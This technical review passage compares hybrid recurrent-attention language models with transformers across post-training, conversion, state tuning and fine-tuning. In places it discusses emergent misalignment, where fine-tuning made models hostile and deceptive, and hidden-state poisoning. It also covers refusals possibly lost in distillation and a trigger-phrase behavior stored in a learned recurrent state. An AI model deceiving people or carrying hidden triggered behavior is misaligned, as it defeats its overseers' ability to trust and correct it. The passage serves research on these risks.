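Merrill and colleagues then applied part of Olmo 3's post-training recipe to the hybrid. They first fine-tuned it on long reasoning traces, then on instructions with direct answers. Finally, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one.

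The hybrid and the transformer received the same instruction and preference data. Their data differed only in the first stage, when the hybrid also received examples of calling software functions.

The table gives selected scores in percent. BBH tests difficult reasoning, and MATH and AIME test competition mathematics. IFEval and IFBench check whether a reply follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges the quality of replies to general requests.

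| Stage just completed | Model | MMLU | BBH | MATH | AIME 2024 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | Olmo 3 | 74.9 | 84.1 | 94.4 | 69.6 | 77.9 | 30.0 | 43.9 |
| Reasoning traces | Olmo Hybrid | 80.5 | 84.6 | 93.8 | 66.2 | 80.4 | 31.6 | 49.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Olmo 3 | 67.1 | 51.0 | 65.1 | 6.7 | 81.7 | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| Instruction tuning | Olmo Hybrid | 71.9 | 47.3 | 66.7 | 6.7 | 81.5 | 29.0 | 25.6 |
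| Preference optimization | Olmo 3 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 79.6 | 23.5 | 82.0 | 29.3 | 43.3 |
| Preference optimization | Olmo Hybrid | 73.6 | 57.3 | 72.9 | 10.1 | 80.5 | 33.3 | 56.3 |

The hybrid's lead of about five points on MMLU hardly changed between training stages, so it probably came from pretraining. Instruction tuning had similar effects on both models. It taught them to answer without reasoning at length first, and both fell to 6.7% on AIME 2024. Their IFEval scores were almost the same.

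The models diverged during preference optimization, even though the data were identical. This stage raised Olmo 3's scores by 14.5 points on MATH and 16.8 on AIME 2024, but the hybrid's by only 6.2 and 3.4. On AlpacaEval the hybrid gained more, 30.7 points to Olmo 3's 21.5. The hybrid seems to have learned more than Olmo 3 did about writing replies that the judge scores highly, and less about solving hard problems.

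This is the best evidence so far that the same training can affect a hybrid and a transformer differently, but it comes from one run per model. An AIME year has only 30 problems, so the final gap on that test is about four problems, although the gaps on BBH, MATH and AIME 2025 are in the same direction. Preference training may also have moved the hybrid further from its starting point, which could explain a larger change in style. Comparing checkpoints where both models have moved equally far would test that explanation.

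Merrill and colleagues say they did not consider how switching to a hybrid affects safety, so there are no refusal scores for the pair. Both models' weights are public, so running a refusal benchmark on them would need no new training.

A hybrid's test results also depend on the software that runs it. The post-trained hybrid scored much lower until the researchers turned off two optimizations in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They suspect that one of these, compilation, introduces small numerical differences that accumulate as the recurrent state updates. Turning compilation back on but storing the state at higher precision gave scores similar to those with the optimizations off, which supports this explanation. An experimenter who overlooked the problem could mistake the effect of rounding errors for the loss of a behavior.

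The safe settings initially cut the hybrid's generation speed to roughly 0.5 to 0.9 times that of Olmo 3, though later fixes recovered much of the difference. The researchers had begun exploring reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate large amounts of text, but they report no results.

### Whether a hybrid needs different teachers

In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Nathan Lambert, who led the post-training, offers an explanation for the mixed results. Much of the early post-training data is text from stronger "teacher" models, which the student learns to imitate. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and Lambert guesses that different base models need different teachers. Ai2 had developed its recipe on transformers, so its data may suit the hybrid less well.

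The guess fits the first stage, where the hybrid ended 2.4 to 3.4 points behind on AIME and on Omega, another mathematics test. It fits the preference stage less well, because after instruction tuning the hybrid was level with Olmo 3 or slightly ahead on every mathematics test, and the large gaps appeared only afterward.

To test this guess, one could have several teachers answer the same prompts and fine-tune both base models on each set of answers, with several seeds. If Lambert is right, the best teacher for the hybrid will differ from the best teacher for Olmo 3. If the hybrid falls behind with every teacher, the cause is probably something other than the choice of teacher. A second transformer with different pretraining would be a helpful addition, because any unfamiliar base model might need its own teacher, regardless of architecture.

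Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the gap could also come from the method used to extend the models to long texts. They also made a version of the hybrid with Olmo 3's method, which they could put through the same post-training to see whether the gap remains.

### Differences in prediction before fine-tuning

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, looked for differences between the two models on ordinary text. They gave both the same passages and computed, for each token x that actually came next,

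gap = log p_hybrid(x) − log p_transformer(x)

A positive gap means that the hybrid predicted the token better. In prose, the gap averaged 0.0384 for content words such as nouns and verbs, and 0.0238 for function words such as "the" and "of". The hybrid therefore assigned them probabilities about 3.9% and 2.4% higher than the transformer did. Its advantage was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones, and almost disappeared when the next token continued a long sequence from earlier in the text.

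They also wrote artificial passages in which the relevant information came 32 to 1,024 tokens before the test. The hybrid was better at identifying which person or object had a given attribute, and the transformer was better at closing an earlier bracket. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) relates these results to attention's ability to look up an exact earlier token and recurrence's ability to keep track of what changes. Li and Merrill present their own explanations as speculative.

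Because of these differences, a behavior that depends on who is speaking or what has happened in a story might be easier to teach a hybrid, while one that requires copying a phrase from the prompt would give it no advantage. But the differences don't explain the post-training results, because the hybrid predicted most kinds of text better and still ended up worse at mathematics. Li and Merrill suggest using token-level comparisons to diagnose post-training. Repeating their comparison after each stage would show which predictions changed in only one model.

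### Converting a transformer into a hybrid

A converted hybrid starts with the transformer's own weights, including any changes from fine-tuning. Conversion also takes much less compute than pretraining. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) converted the transformers Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B-RL using about 3 billion training tokens for each.

The hybrid model, called the student, kept every fourth attention layer of the original transformer and used Gated DeltaNet in place of the others, for a total of 9 attention layers and 27 recurrent ones. Its embeddings, MLPs and output layer were copied unchanged from the original. The original's query, key and value matrices served as starting values for the new layers.

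The gates have no counterpart in the transformer, so their values can't be copied from it. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) sets them from statistics of the original model's attention and then briefly adjusts each new layer. Students initialized this way needed 4.9 to 9.2 times fewer training tokens to reach the same level of recovery as students initialized by simple copying.

The student then learns to imitate the original model, its teacher. In the first stage, Raje and colleagues trained only the new layers, to minimize the average of

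‖hₗₜ − ĥₗₜ‖²

where hₗₜ is the teacher's hidden state at layer l and token t, and ĥₗₜ is the student's. In the second stage, they trained all the weights on fixed passages of web text, code and mathematics, to minimize

KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ_y p_T(y) log [p_T(y) / p_S(y)]

Here p_T(y) and p_S(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to y as the next token. This loss is large when the student gives little probability to a token that is likely under the teacher.

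Before the last stage, the student had trained only on text from other sources, so it had not learned to recover from its own mistakes. In the last stage, the student generated its own responses, the teacher scored every token, and training minimized the reverse KL divergence, KL(p_S ‖ p_T). This loss penalizes the student for choosing tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. After 400 million tokens of this training, the student from Qwen3-4B solved 33.3% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 17.5% after the same amount of training on text generated by the teacher.

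After 2 billion such tokens, the Qwen student matched its teacher at finding facts in long texts, a task that earlier converted models often fail. It retained 83% of the teacher's average score in mathematics and 87% on common-sense questions. The MiMo student retained 93% in mathematics and 94% on common-sense questions.

Distillation may not transfer a behavior that the training text never elicits, which is why some unlearning methods use it. In the last stage of training, Raje and colleagues used prompts on mathematics, general instructions and retrieval, but no set of harmful requests. If the student began to comply with requests its teacher refuses, this stage would have done little or nothing to correct it. The student might still refuse them, because it inherited the teacher's MLPs and a quarter of its attention layers.

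Training the student also changes its behavior, so a loss after conversion may not come from the new layers. In *Empirical Evaluation of Knowledge Distillation from Transformers to Subquadratic Language Models*, Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025) replaced all the attention in a 360-million-parameter transformer with several types of recurrent layers and, as a control, with freshly initialized attention. When trained only to imitate the teacher's outputs, the student with fresh attention recovered about 92% of the teacher's average score, as did several of the recurrent students.

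When training also matched hidden states, the student with fresh attention rose to 99.9% and the best recurrent student to 94.7%, but DeltaNet fell from about 92% to 88.9%. Much of the loss in the simpler setup therefore came from discarding the trained attention, regardless of what replaced it. The recurrent students were purely recurrent rather than hybrid, and the tests covered general ability, but a study of refusals could also use a student with fresh attention as a control.

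### Converted models that bypass their recurrent layers

A converted model can match its teacher without using the new layers much. In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) found this in parallel hybrids they made with a method called LoLCATs. Each converted layer combines sliding-window attention over the last 64 tokens with linear attention over everything earlier. Linear attention is a simple recurrent layer that adds each key and value to its state, with no decay or overwriting.

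Benfeghoul and colleagues converted instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. They then set the output of one branch to zero while the model ran, and also tested a model that the LoLCATs developers released. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Active parts | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | Llama3.1-8B, released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 68.26 | 71.32 | 73.01 |
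| Window and linear attention | 65.48 | 67.55 | 71.08 |
| Window only | 65.56 | 66.08 | 71.45 |
| Linear attention only | 34.78 | 33.55 | 33.96 |
| No attention | 34.40 | 34.17 | 33.93 |

Removing the linear branch barely reduced performance, and models with only that branch did no better than models with no attention at all. Llama3-8B still relied partly on its linear branch, losing 6.5 points on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, without it. Benchmark questions are often short, so the attention window may cover most of what the model needs. The linear branch might matter more in long conversations.

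The main cause appears to be the training objective. LoLCATs trains the sum of the two branches to match the original attention, so the linear branch can remain useless if the window's output is enough to produce the match. When Benfeghoul and colleagues trained the linear branch alone to match the original attention, it scored 47.2% on its own in Mistral, compared with 35.4% under the combined objective. They also kept the linear branch in use by switching off the window at random during training, or by adding the window only after the linear branch had learned. With these changes, the models still recovered over 95% of the original performance.

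In a model with this bypass, inherited behavior on short prompts probably depends on the windowed attention and the MLPs, so editing the linear branch would do little to remove it. A probe might find traces of the behavior in the recurrent state even though the model hardly uses that state. But the two branches share their query, key and value matrices, so a change to those matrices can affect both.

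Other conversions may not have this problem. In *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026) combined a 512-token window with mLSTM, a recurrent layer with learned gates, using mixing weights that the model computes for each token. Based on these weights, they report that both branches contribute considerably. But a branch can receive weight even if the model would work as well without its output, so switching off each branch, as Benfeghoul and colleagues did, would be a stronger test.

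Raje and colleagues compared their hybrids with versions that used sliding-window attention in place of Gated DeltaNet. The windowed versions did far worse (17.4% against 92.0% on a set of 500 MATH problems for Qwen), but they had no distillation, so the comparison doesn't show how much the recurrent layers contribute. In a sequential hybrid like theirs, the retained full-attention layers could also account for most of the accuracy.

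### Instruction following and refusal after conversion

Hauzenberger and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of instruction following before and after conversion. They converted instruction-tuned Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B models. For each, they trained separate students for mathematics, science, code and instruction following, then averaged the students' weights. GPT-5.1 graded replies on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and gave the merged students higher scores than their teachers. On IFEval, the Llama student trained for instruction following scored lower than its teacher, and merging closed much of the gap.

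These scores don't show that instruction following survived the conversion. Each student trained on about 5 billion tokens from its own field, with a loss that weighted predicting that text at 0.9 and imitating the teacher at 0.1. The instruction data may have taught the behavior again, which would also explain how a student could outscore its teacher.

None of these conversion studies reports refusal rates before and after conversion in its main results. A direct test would take a transformer that refuses harmful requests, convert it using text that contains no refusals, and measure the refusal rate at each stage. The original transformer should receive the same further training with its layers unchanged, because that training might weaken refusals by itself.

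### How much size and seed matter on their own

The same examples can produce very different dispositions even in models with the same architecture. In 2025, researchers found that GPT-4o became hostile and deceptive on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, which is called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested for it in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, none of which is a recurrent hybrid.

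They trained LoRA adapters on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model rated the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They measured emergent misalignment as how much lower the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version. They did this with two random seeds.

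Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant effect with both seeds. Three models showed it with one seed, and seven with neither. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 0.99 points with one seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 points with the other, which was highly significant. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.06 with one seed and 4.42 with the other, a gap larger than the whole effect in Qwen3-235B. Larger models tended to show more misalignment (r = 0.67), but the models above 200 billion parameters account for most of that correlation.

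The amount of training also mattered. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. If a hybrid and a transformer were compared at step 20, a difference like this between seeds could look like an effect of architecture. Testing several checkpoints and seeds would help avoid that mistake.

The two Olmo models would suit such an experiment, but insecure code might be a poor choice of training data. With only 7 billion parameters each, both models might stay aligned, and the experiment would not show whether their layers matter. Reckless medical advice produced significant misalignment in all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it, including small ones, so it would be more likely to misalign both Olmo models and allow a comparison.

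## Behaviors stored in the recurrent state instead of the weights

Most fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In a model with recurrent layers, a developer can instead freeze every weight and train the initial recurrent state, which is normally zero. The learned state fades as the model reads, and anyone who controls how the model loads can remove it. A pure transformer has no recurrent state, so its nearest equivalent is prefix tuning, which adds learned entries for the attention layers to look up.

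### S0 tuning

Young calls the method S0 tuning, after S₀, the state before the first token. *State Tuning* (2025) had already tuned only the state of RWKV-7, a pure recurrent model. Young applied the idea to hybrids in four steps:

1. For each recurrent layer, create a tensor with the same shape as the layer's state and fill it with zeros. Qwen3.5-4B has 24 such layers, each with 32 heads and a 128 × 128 matrix per head, for a total of 12.6 million numbers.
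2. Multiply the tensors by a fixed scale c and load them as the starting state.
3. Run the model on prompts followed by correct answers, and compute the loss below.
4. Adjust the tensors to reduce the loss, keep the weights fixed, and repeat. Young used 20 steps, which took about three minutes on one graphics card.

L(S₀) = (1/N) Σᵢ CE(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; c S₀)) + λ Σₗ ‖S₀⁽ˡ⁾‖²

The first term is the prediction loss on the answer tokens, averaged over N examples, where xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is its answer and f is the frozen model. The second term, summed over the layers l, keeps the learned state small. After the first token, the learned state is part of the running state, so it adds no computation.

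Young trained on about 48 correct programs, the same ones used in the LoRA runs. The unmodified model had written them to solve problems from HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The table gives the percentage of the 84 test problems solved on the first attempt. It includes standard deviations across seeds where Young compared S0 tuning with LoRA.

| Model | Unmodified | LoRA | S0 tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
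| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 14.3 | – | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 16.7 | – | 35.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 48.8 | 61.5 ± 5.1 | 72.2 ± 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.1 | – | 76.1 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 40.5 | 71.4 ± 2.4 | 71.8 ± 1.3 |

On Qwen3.5-4B, where the LoRA adapters covered only attention, S0 tuning clearly beat LoRA over ten seeds. The two methods tied over three seeds on Falcon, where the adapters also covered the recurrent layers. Part of S0 tuning's advantage on Qwen may therefore come from where Young put the adapters.

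The best scale c also depends on the model. At 0.07, the best value for Qwen, Falcon's score rose by only 8.3 points, while values of 0.6 to 0.7 produced the result in the table. At 2.0, Falcon did worse than with no tuning. Anyone who tries the method on a new model at only one scale could wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

The 0.8-billion-parameter model gained 2.6 points, with a standard deviation of 3.7, so the gain may be due to chance. The 2-billion-parameter model gained 19 points, although its state is the same size (4.7 million numbers) and it had solved only slightly more problems before tuning, so the size of the state can't explain the smaller model's weak result. Young suggests that larger models have more latent ability for the state to bring out. The training data are consistent with this, because they consist of the model's own solutions and so contain little that it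 doesn't already know. The large gain at 9 billion parameters probably has a similar cause. Young had switched off written reasoning, which hurt that model more than the smaller one, and the learned state may have made up for the loss.

Gains outside programming were smaller, at 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 2.8 on GSM8K. Spider, which tests writing database queries, showed no gain. Young argues that this is because such queries tend to begin alike, which leaves the starting state little to change.

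### How fast the learned state fades

To see how the learned state fades, suppose one Gated DeltaNet layer reads the same inputs twice, once from the learned state and once from zero. Both runs write the same new content, so the writes cancel when we subtract one state from the other. The difference Dₜ follows

Dₜ = αₜ Dₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ)

and since D₀ = c S₀, after t tokens it is

Dₜ = c S₀ G₁ G₂ … Gₜ, with Gᵢ = αᵢ (I − βᵢ kᵢ kᵢᵀ)

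Mamba-2 has no overwrite, so Gᵢ is just the decay factor αᵢ. With a constant factor of 0.999, half of the learned state remains after 693 tokens, 37% after 1,000, and about 0.005% after 10,000.

The overwrite in Gated DeltaNet can only speed up this forgetting. With βᵢ = 0.5, each overwrite halves what the state holds under the current key, so after three tokens with the same key, an eighth of it remains, not counting decay. The product of the gates is therefore an upper limit on what survives, as Mia and Amini (2026) point out for Qwen3.5 in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*.

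Actual decay factors vary widely between heads. *FlashQLA* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured them in two models from the newer Qwen3.8 series, which also uses Gated DeltaNet. The gates alone reduced old content to less than 0.005% within 8,000 tokens in 66.9% of the heads of the 27-billion-parameter model and 80.7% of the heads of the 2.4-trillion-parameter model. In most heads, old content therefore decays faster than in the example with 0.999.

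A few heads keep information for much longer. *SpectralShift* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counted the directions in the state of a pure Gated DeltaNet model that keep at least 37% of their content over a given distance, with overwriting taken into account. It found 1,036 such directions in only 18 heads over 6,535 tokens, and 984 in only 15 heads over 26,195 tokens. A learned state concentrated in these directions could last through a long document. S0 tuning may favor them somewhat, because content that disappears before the answer begins has little effect on the loss. But when training prompts are short, the learned state only has to last a short time.

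Changing the decay rates would also change how long a learned state lasts. Doubling every rate squares the remaining share, so 37% becomes about 14%. Mia and Amini tested changes like this on ordinary Qwen3.5 models with no learned state. On a set of math problems, doubling the rates shortened the models' written reasoning by 12% to 23% with no detected loss of accuracy, while halving them lengthened it by 32% to 55%. The recurrent memory evidently affects how these models behave over long answers, even though their attention layers can still access the whole text.

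*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports that input text can also disrupt the state of a pure Mamba model. Its results for hybrids are mixed.

### Why the behavior can outlast the learned state

A model generates each token based on the text so far, including its own output. Suppose a learned initial state S₀ makes a model answer in verse. The recurrent layers write the first lines into the state, and the attention layers store them in the cache. The model is then likely to continue in verse, even if nothing remains of S₀.

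Young's measurements partly support this. In one run, S0 tuning corrected 27 of Qwen3.5-4B's wrong answers. In 23 of them, the new answer differed from the old one at the first character, and the other four diverged by character 36. Young also compared the model's predictions with and without the learned state, using a relative measure based on KL divergence, and found that the state's effect had fallen to 0.03% by the end of the prompt. Young concludes that a slight remaining bias changes the first character and that the rest of the answer follows from it.

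These two findings are hard to reconcile. The prediction at the last prompt token determines how the answer starts. If the learned state barely changed that prediction, it should alter the first character only where two options were almost tied, and 23 such ties among 84 problems seems like a lot. Perhaps the initial effect was so large that 0.03% of it is still substantial. Reporting the first-token probabilities for those 23 problems would help settle this.

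In a hybrid, the learned state can also act through the attention cache. The derivation above holds only for the first recurrent layer, the only one whose inputs are the same in both runs. Later layers receive altered inputs from the first token on, and the attention layers compute keys and values from these altered inputs. Those keys and values stay in the cache after S₀ has faded.

There is also evidence that a recurrent state can hold a style. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had hybrids read a context, then deleted either the recurrent state or the attention cache before asking a question. When the context included an instruction to answer only in a certain language, Qwen3.5-4B complied 97% of the time with both memories, 70% with only the recurrent state, and 1% with only the cache. Accuracy at looking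 up a value in a short dictionary was 0% with only the state and 89% with only the cache. Olmo Hybrid behaved similarly.

A learned starting state is therefore probably better suited to a language or tone than to exact facts. Personas depended mainly on the recurrent state in most of the models, but in Falcon-H1-7B and 34B the cache alone preserved them better than the recurrent state did (29% against 25% in the 7B model, and 33% against 18% in the 34B). These states came from real text that the model had just read, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect of a trained starting state would last.

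The recurrent state can also influence what attention retrieves. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) tested this in one hybrid by copying the states of three recurrent layers from one prompt into another, just before the last token. In 99% of cases, the model then retrieved the entry requested in the first prompt. Copying states from two other groups of layers had no effect.

Rereading earlier text can't preserve every behavior. A planted reply to a secret phrase doesn't appear in the text until someone uses the phrase. If the phrase first appears after 10,000 ordinary tokens, the behavior depends on what remains of the learned state and its effects in the cache. A style is more likely to last, though a long pasted document in another style might interrupt it. One could test this by inserting increasingly long neutral passages before the first reply and, in a separate test, between later replies.

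### Adding an offset at every token

State-offset tuning avoids the fading. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *State-offset Tuning*, add the same learned vector h′ each time the layer reads its state. For one channel of a Mamba layer, let aᵢ = exp(Δᵢ A) be the decay factors at token i, and yₜ the original output. Training the starting state gives

ŷₜ = yₜ + Cₜ (a₁ a₂ … aₜ) h′

while the offset gives

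ŷₜ = yₜ + Cₜ h′

No decay factors multiply h′, so it contributes as much at token 10,000 as at token 10, apart from changes in Cₜ. The layer doesn't write h′ into its running state, so the offset doesn't build up.

Kang and colleagues tested both methods on pure Mamba and Mamba-2 models. The table gives percent accuracy on Spider and the average GLUE score. For these results, they applied LoRA only to the inner parameters of the recurrent layers.

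| Method | Mamba 1.4B, Spider | Mamba 2.8B, Spider | Mamba-2 1.3B, Spider | Mamba 130M, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 39.7 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 68.6 |
| Starting state | 51.8 | 59.7 | 54.3 | 77.4 |
| State offset | 57.4 | 65.0 | 58.5 | 78.5 |
| LoRA | 56.3 | 63.9 | 45.4 | 78.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 66.2 | 71.8 | 64.8 | 80.5 |

The offset beat the starting state in every comparison, by 4.2 to 5.6 points on Spider and by 1.1 on GLUE. Kang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the GLUE gap could be noise. The offset's small lead over LoRA in the Mamba models also depends on which weights LoRA adapts, since LoRA works better when applied to the input projections, as Galim and colleagues did.

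These results also make Young's explanation for Spider less convincing. Training only the starting state worked fairly well on Spider, and in Mamba-2 it beat LoRA on the inner parameters. The models were trained on about 6,900 Spider examples, so the amount and kind of training data may matter more than how similar the queries' openings are.

The only result for the offset in a hybrid model comes from Qwen3.5-4B, where Young found a gain of 27.1 points on HumanEval, compared with 23.5 for S0 tuning in the same ten-seed rerun. The offset requires additional computation at every token. Its advantage over S0 tuning would probably be larger in long conversations, because the starting state would have more time to fade.

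### Comparison with prefix tuning

Prefix tuning gives each attention layer some learned keys and values that come before those of the text. If P_K and P_V are the learned entries, the layer attends to

K̃ = [P_K; K] and Ṽ = [P_V; V]

The learned entries stay in the cache, and no decay factor shrinks them. They do compete with a growing number of other tokens. With m learned entries and t tokens of text, and a match score that is higher by s for the learned entries, their share of the attention is

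m eˢ / (m eˢ + t)

With a prefix of 30 entries and a text of 10,000 tokens, the prefix's share is 0.3% if all scores are equal and about 55% if s = 6. A prefix can therefore keep its influence over a long text if the model's queries match it well. Even if they don't, its share falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, far more slowly than the exponential decay of a recurrent state.

In a pure state-space model, prefix tuning loses this advantage. The layer compresses the learned entries into its state before the text begins, so a suitable starting state could have the same effect. Kang and colleagues make this argument formally, and it is consistent with the lower scores for prefix tuning in their table.

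Young also tried prefix tuning on a transformer, Qwen2.5-3B, and it lowered HumanEval accuracy by 13.9 points on average. Young takes this as a sign that recurrence is key to the success of S0 tuning, but the evidence is weak. Young tested three learning rates with three seeds each, on a model from a different generation than Qwen3.5-4B. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that prefix tuning in transformers matched full fine-tuning while training about 0.1% as many parameters, and often did better when data were scarce. A more informative control would train a prefix for the attention layers of Qwen3.5-4B on the same 48 solutions.

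### Removing a learned state or offset

Neither method changes the weights, so the behavior can be removed without further training. Setting the starting state back to zero, or deleting the offset, restores the original model exactly. Unlike removing a LoRA adapter from the weights, this requires no saved copy, because the original starting state is known to be zero. The behavior therefore has no resistance to deliberate removal by someone who controls how the model loads, but a user who only sends messages can't remove it this way.

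The reset applies to new text. In a conversation under way, the cache and the current state still carry effects of the learned state, so the model has to reread the text from the beginning to remove them. Even then, its earlier replies remain in the text and may lead it to continue in the same style.

Software can also discard a learned state by accident. Afendulev and colleagues found that most public implementations of hybrid layers use a restored state only when they process one token at a time. When they process several tokens at once, they start from a zero state and report no error. In one model, restoring the state made no difference to the predictions until the researchers fed in the tokens one by one. An experimenter who missed this could conclude that a behavior had faded when the program had never used the learned state. A simple check is to compare the model's predictions with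 and without that state.

Resetting the state may no longer remove the behavior if a developer later fine-tunes the model on replies it generated with the learned state, because that training could put the behavior into the weights.

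## What later training erases

Resetting a learned starting state immediately removes the behavior it produces, whereas a behavior in the weights lasts until further training changes them. Developers often remove such a behavior by accident when they train the model for a new purpose on unrelated examples. The most detailed study of this kind of loss in hybrid language models is about the ability to find a fact in a long text.

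### Reasoning traces and long-range recall

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, fine-tuned four converted hybrids on written-out solutions to math problems for 100 steps of 128 examples each. Three were HypeNet models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, which the researchers had converted from transformers themselves, and the fourth was Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron-2B. They tested the models before and after this short fine-tuning, using the same kind of hidden-item test as Yang and colleagues. The easiest version hides a passkey in repetitive filler, and the two harder ones hide a number or a long random identifier in ordinary essays.

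The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on the harder versions at 64,000 and 256,000 tokens. In the repaired models, the researchers restored some of the old attention weights, as explained below.

| Model | Stage | Number, 64K | Number, 256K | Identifier, 64K | Identifier, 256K | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | before | 91.0 | 22.2 | 48.0 | 40.6 | 52.6 |
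| Jet-Nemotron-2B | after | 28.4 | 11.6 | 33.6 | 27.8 | 71.9 |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | repaired | 34.0 | 7.6 | 39.0 | 34.0 | 71.2 |
| HypeNet-2B | before | 94.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 | 23.4 | 2.2 |
| HypeNet-2B | after | 81.8 | 41.8 | 32.6 | 10.6 | 40.8 |
| HypeNet-2B | repaired | 91.2 | 40.8 | 52.8 | 30.2 | 41.2 |
| HypeNet-5B | before | 99.8 | 93.4 | 94.2 | 75.2 | 4.1 |
| HypeNet-5B | after | 100.0 | 83.6 | 96.6 | 65.4 | 61.3 |
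| HypeNet-5B | repaired | 100.0 | 85.4 | 96.4 | 76.4 | 60.9 |
| HypeNet-9B | before | 95.8 | 67.2 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 15.3 |
| HypeNet-9B | after | 64.2 | 9.4 | 90.0 | 22.8 | 62.3 |
| HypeNet-9B | repaired | 100.0 | 19.6 | 97.0 | 42.6 | 59.3 |

All four models got better at math and worse at recall over 256,000 tokens. Every model still found the passkey at that length at least 98.6% of the time, so a broken answer format can't explain the losses. HypeNet-9B's recall improved at 32,000 tokens, from 64.2% to 89.0% on numbers and from 53.0% to 98.2% on identifiers, so the fine-tuning seems to have damaged recall mainly at long distances. This pattern across models is stronger evidence than the cross-task losses in Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1, although the size of the loss varies widely. On numbers at 256,000 tokens, HypeNet-9B lost 58 points and HypeNet-5B lost 10.

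The HypeNet models were converted and fine-tuned on texts of at most 16,384 tokens. The longest test is 16 times that length. Because neither stage trained the models on texts that long, their ability to handle them may be especially easy to lose.

The training data mattered too. When Zhou and colleagues used ordinary instructions and answers from the Tulu 3 dataset instead, HypeNet-9B improved from 67.2% to 78.4% on numbers at 256,000 tokens and from 52.0% to 86.8% on identifiers. A second set of reasoning traces, which improved the models' programming, lowered HypeNet-9B's score on numbers to 22.4%. According to the paper's text, the repair raised HypeNet-5B's identifier score from 75.2% to 79.4%. In the paper's table, however, 75.2% is the score before any fine-tuning. Training on these traces raised it to 91.4%, and the repair then lowered it to 79.4%. Later training can also improve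 recall in pure recurrent models, as continued training on paraphrased text did for Mamba-2.8B in *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025).

### Why nearby tokens might dominate the training signal

Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss to the query and key matrices of the remaining attention layers, which determine how strongly each token attends to each earlier one. Let eₜₛ be the match score between token t and an earlier token s. Training changes the query and key matrices only through these scores, and the signal for one score is

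∂L/∂eₜₛ = wₜₛ Gₜ·(vₛ − oₜ)

Here L is the loss, wₜₛ is the attention weight, vₛ is the value at token s, oₜ is the attention head's output, and Gₜ is the gradient of L with respect to oₜ. If the signal is strong for nearby pairs and weak for distant ones, training will fit the matrices to nearby pairs, and long-range matching may get worse.

To argue that the signal does weaken with distance, the researchers make three main assumptions:

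1. A reasoning trace moves through a finite set of hidden steps. Each step depends only on the previous one, and each token depends only on the current step. The link between two steps then fades by at least a factor ρ < 1 with each token between them.
2. The vectors Gₜ and vₛ have a maximum length.
3. The model is already close to optimal, so the expected value of Gₜ, given the text so far, is zero.

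From these they derive

g(τ) ≤ C exp(−τ/W), with W = −1 / ln ρ

where g(τ) is the average size of the signal between tokens that are τ apart, and C depends only on the maximum lengths. As an illustration, if ρ = 0.99, then W is about 100 tokens. The bound is 37% of C at a distance of 100 tokens and about 0.004% of C at 1,000.

The proof has a gap because it bounds the size of the average signal, whereas the theorem is about the signal's average size. A signal that is +1 half the time and −1 the other half averages zero, but its average size is 1. The third assumption makes the average signal zero at every distance, so the proof doesn't establish that distant pairs receive less training.

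The theorem also doesn't explain why reasoning traces would do more damage than other text. The researchers measured how long tokens keep recurring in a text and found a decay length of about 172 tokens for reasoning traces and 115 for general prose. In their model, the same ρ governs both this repetition and the training signal, so the bound should be looser for the traces. They argue that the damage depends on the mismatch between the distances the text requires and those that training reinforces, but this mismatch is an empirical finding that doesn't follow from the theorem.

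The measurements are better evidence. In HypeNet-2B, the size of the signal fell roughly exponentially with distance. But the signal includes the attention weight wₜₛ as a factor, so a distant token that gets little attention also gets little signal, whatever the structure of the text. In the most affected layer of HypeNet-5B, 25 of 32 heads attended to closer tokens after fine-tuning, which is consistent with the proposed cause.

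### Restoring the old query and key weights

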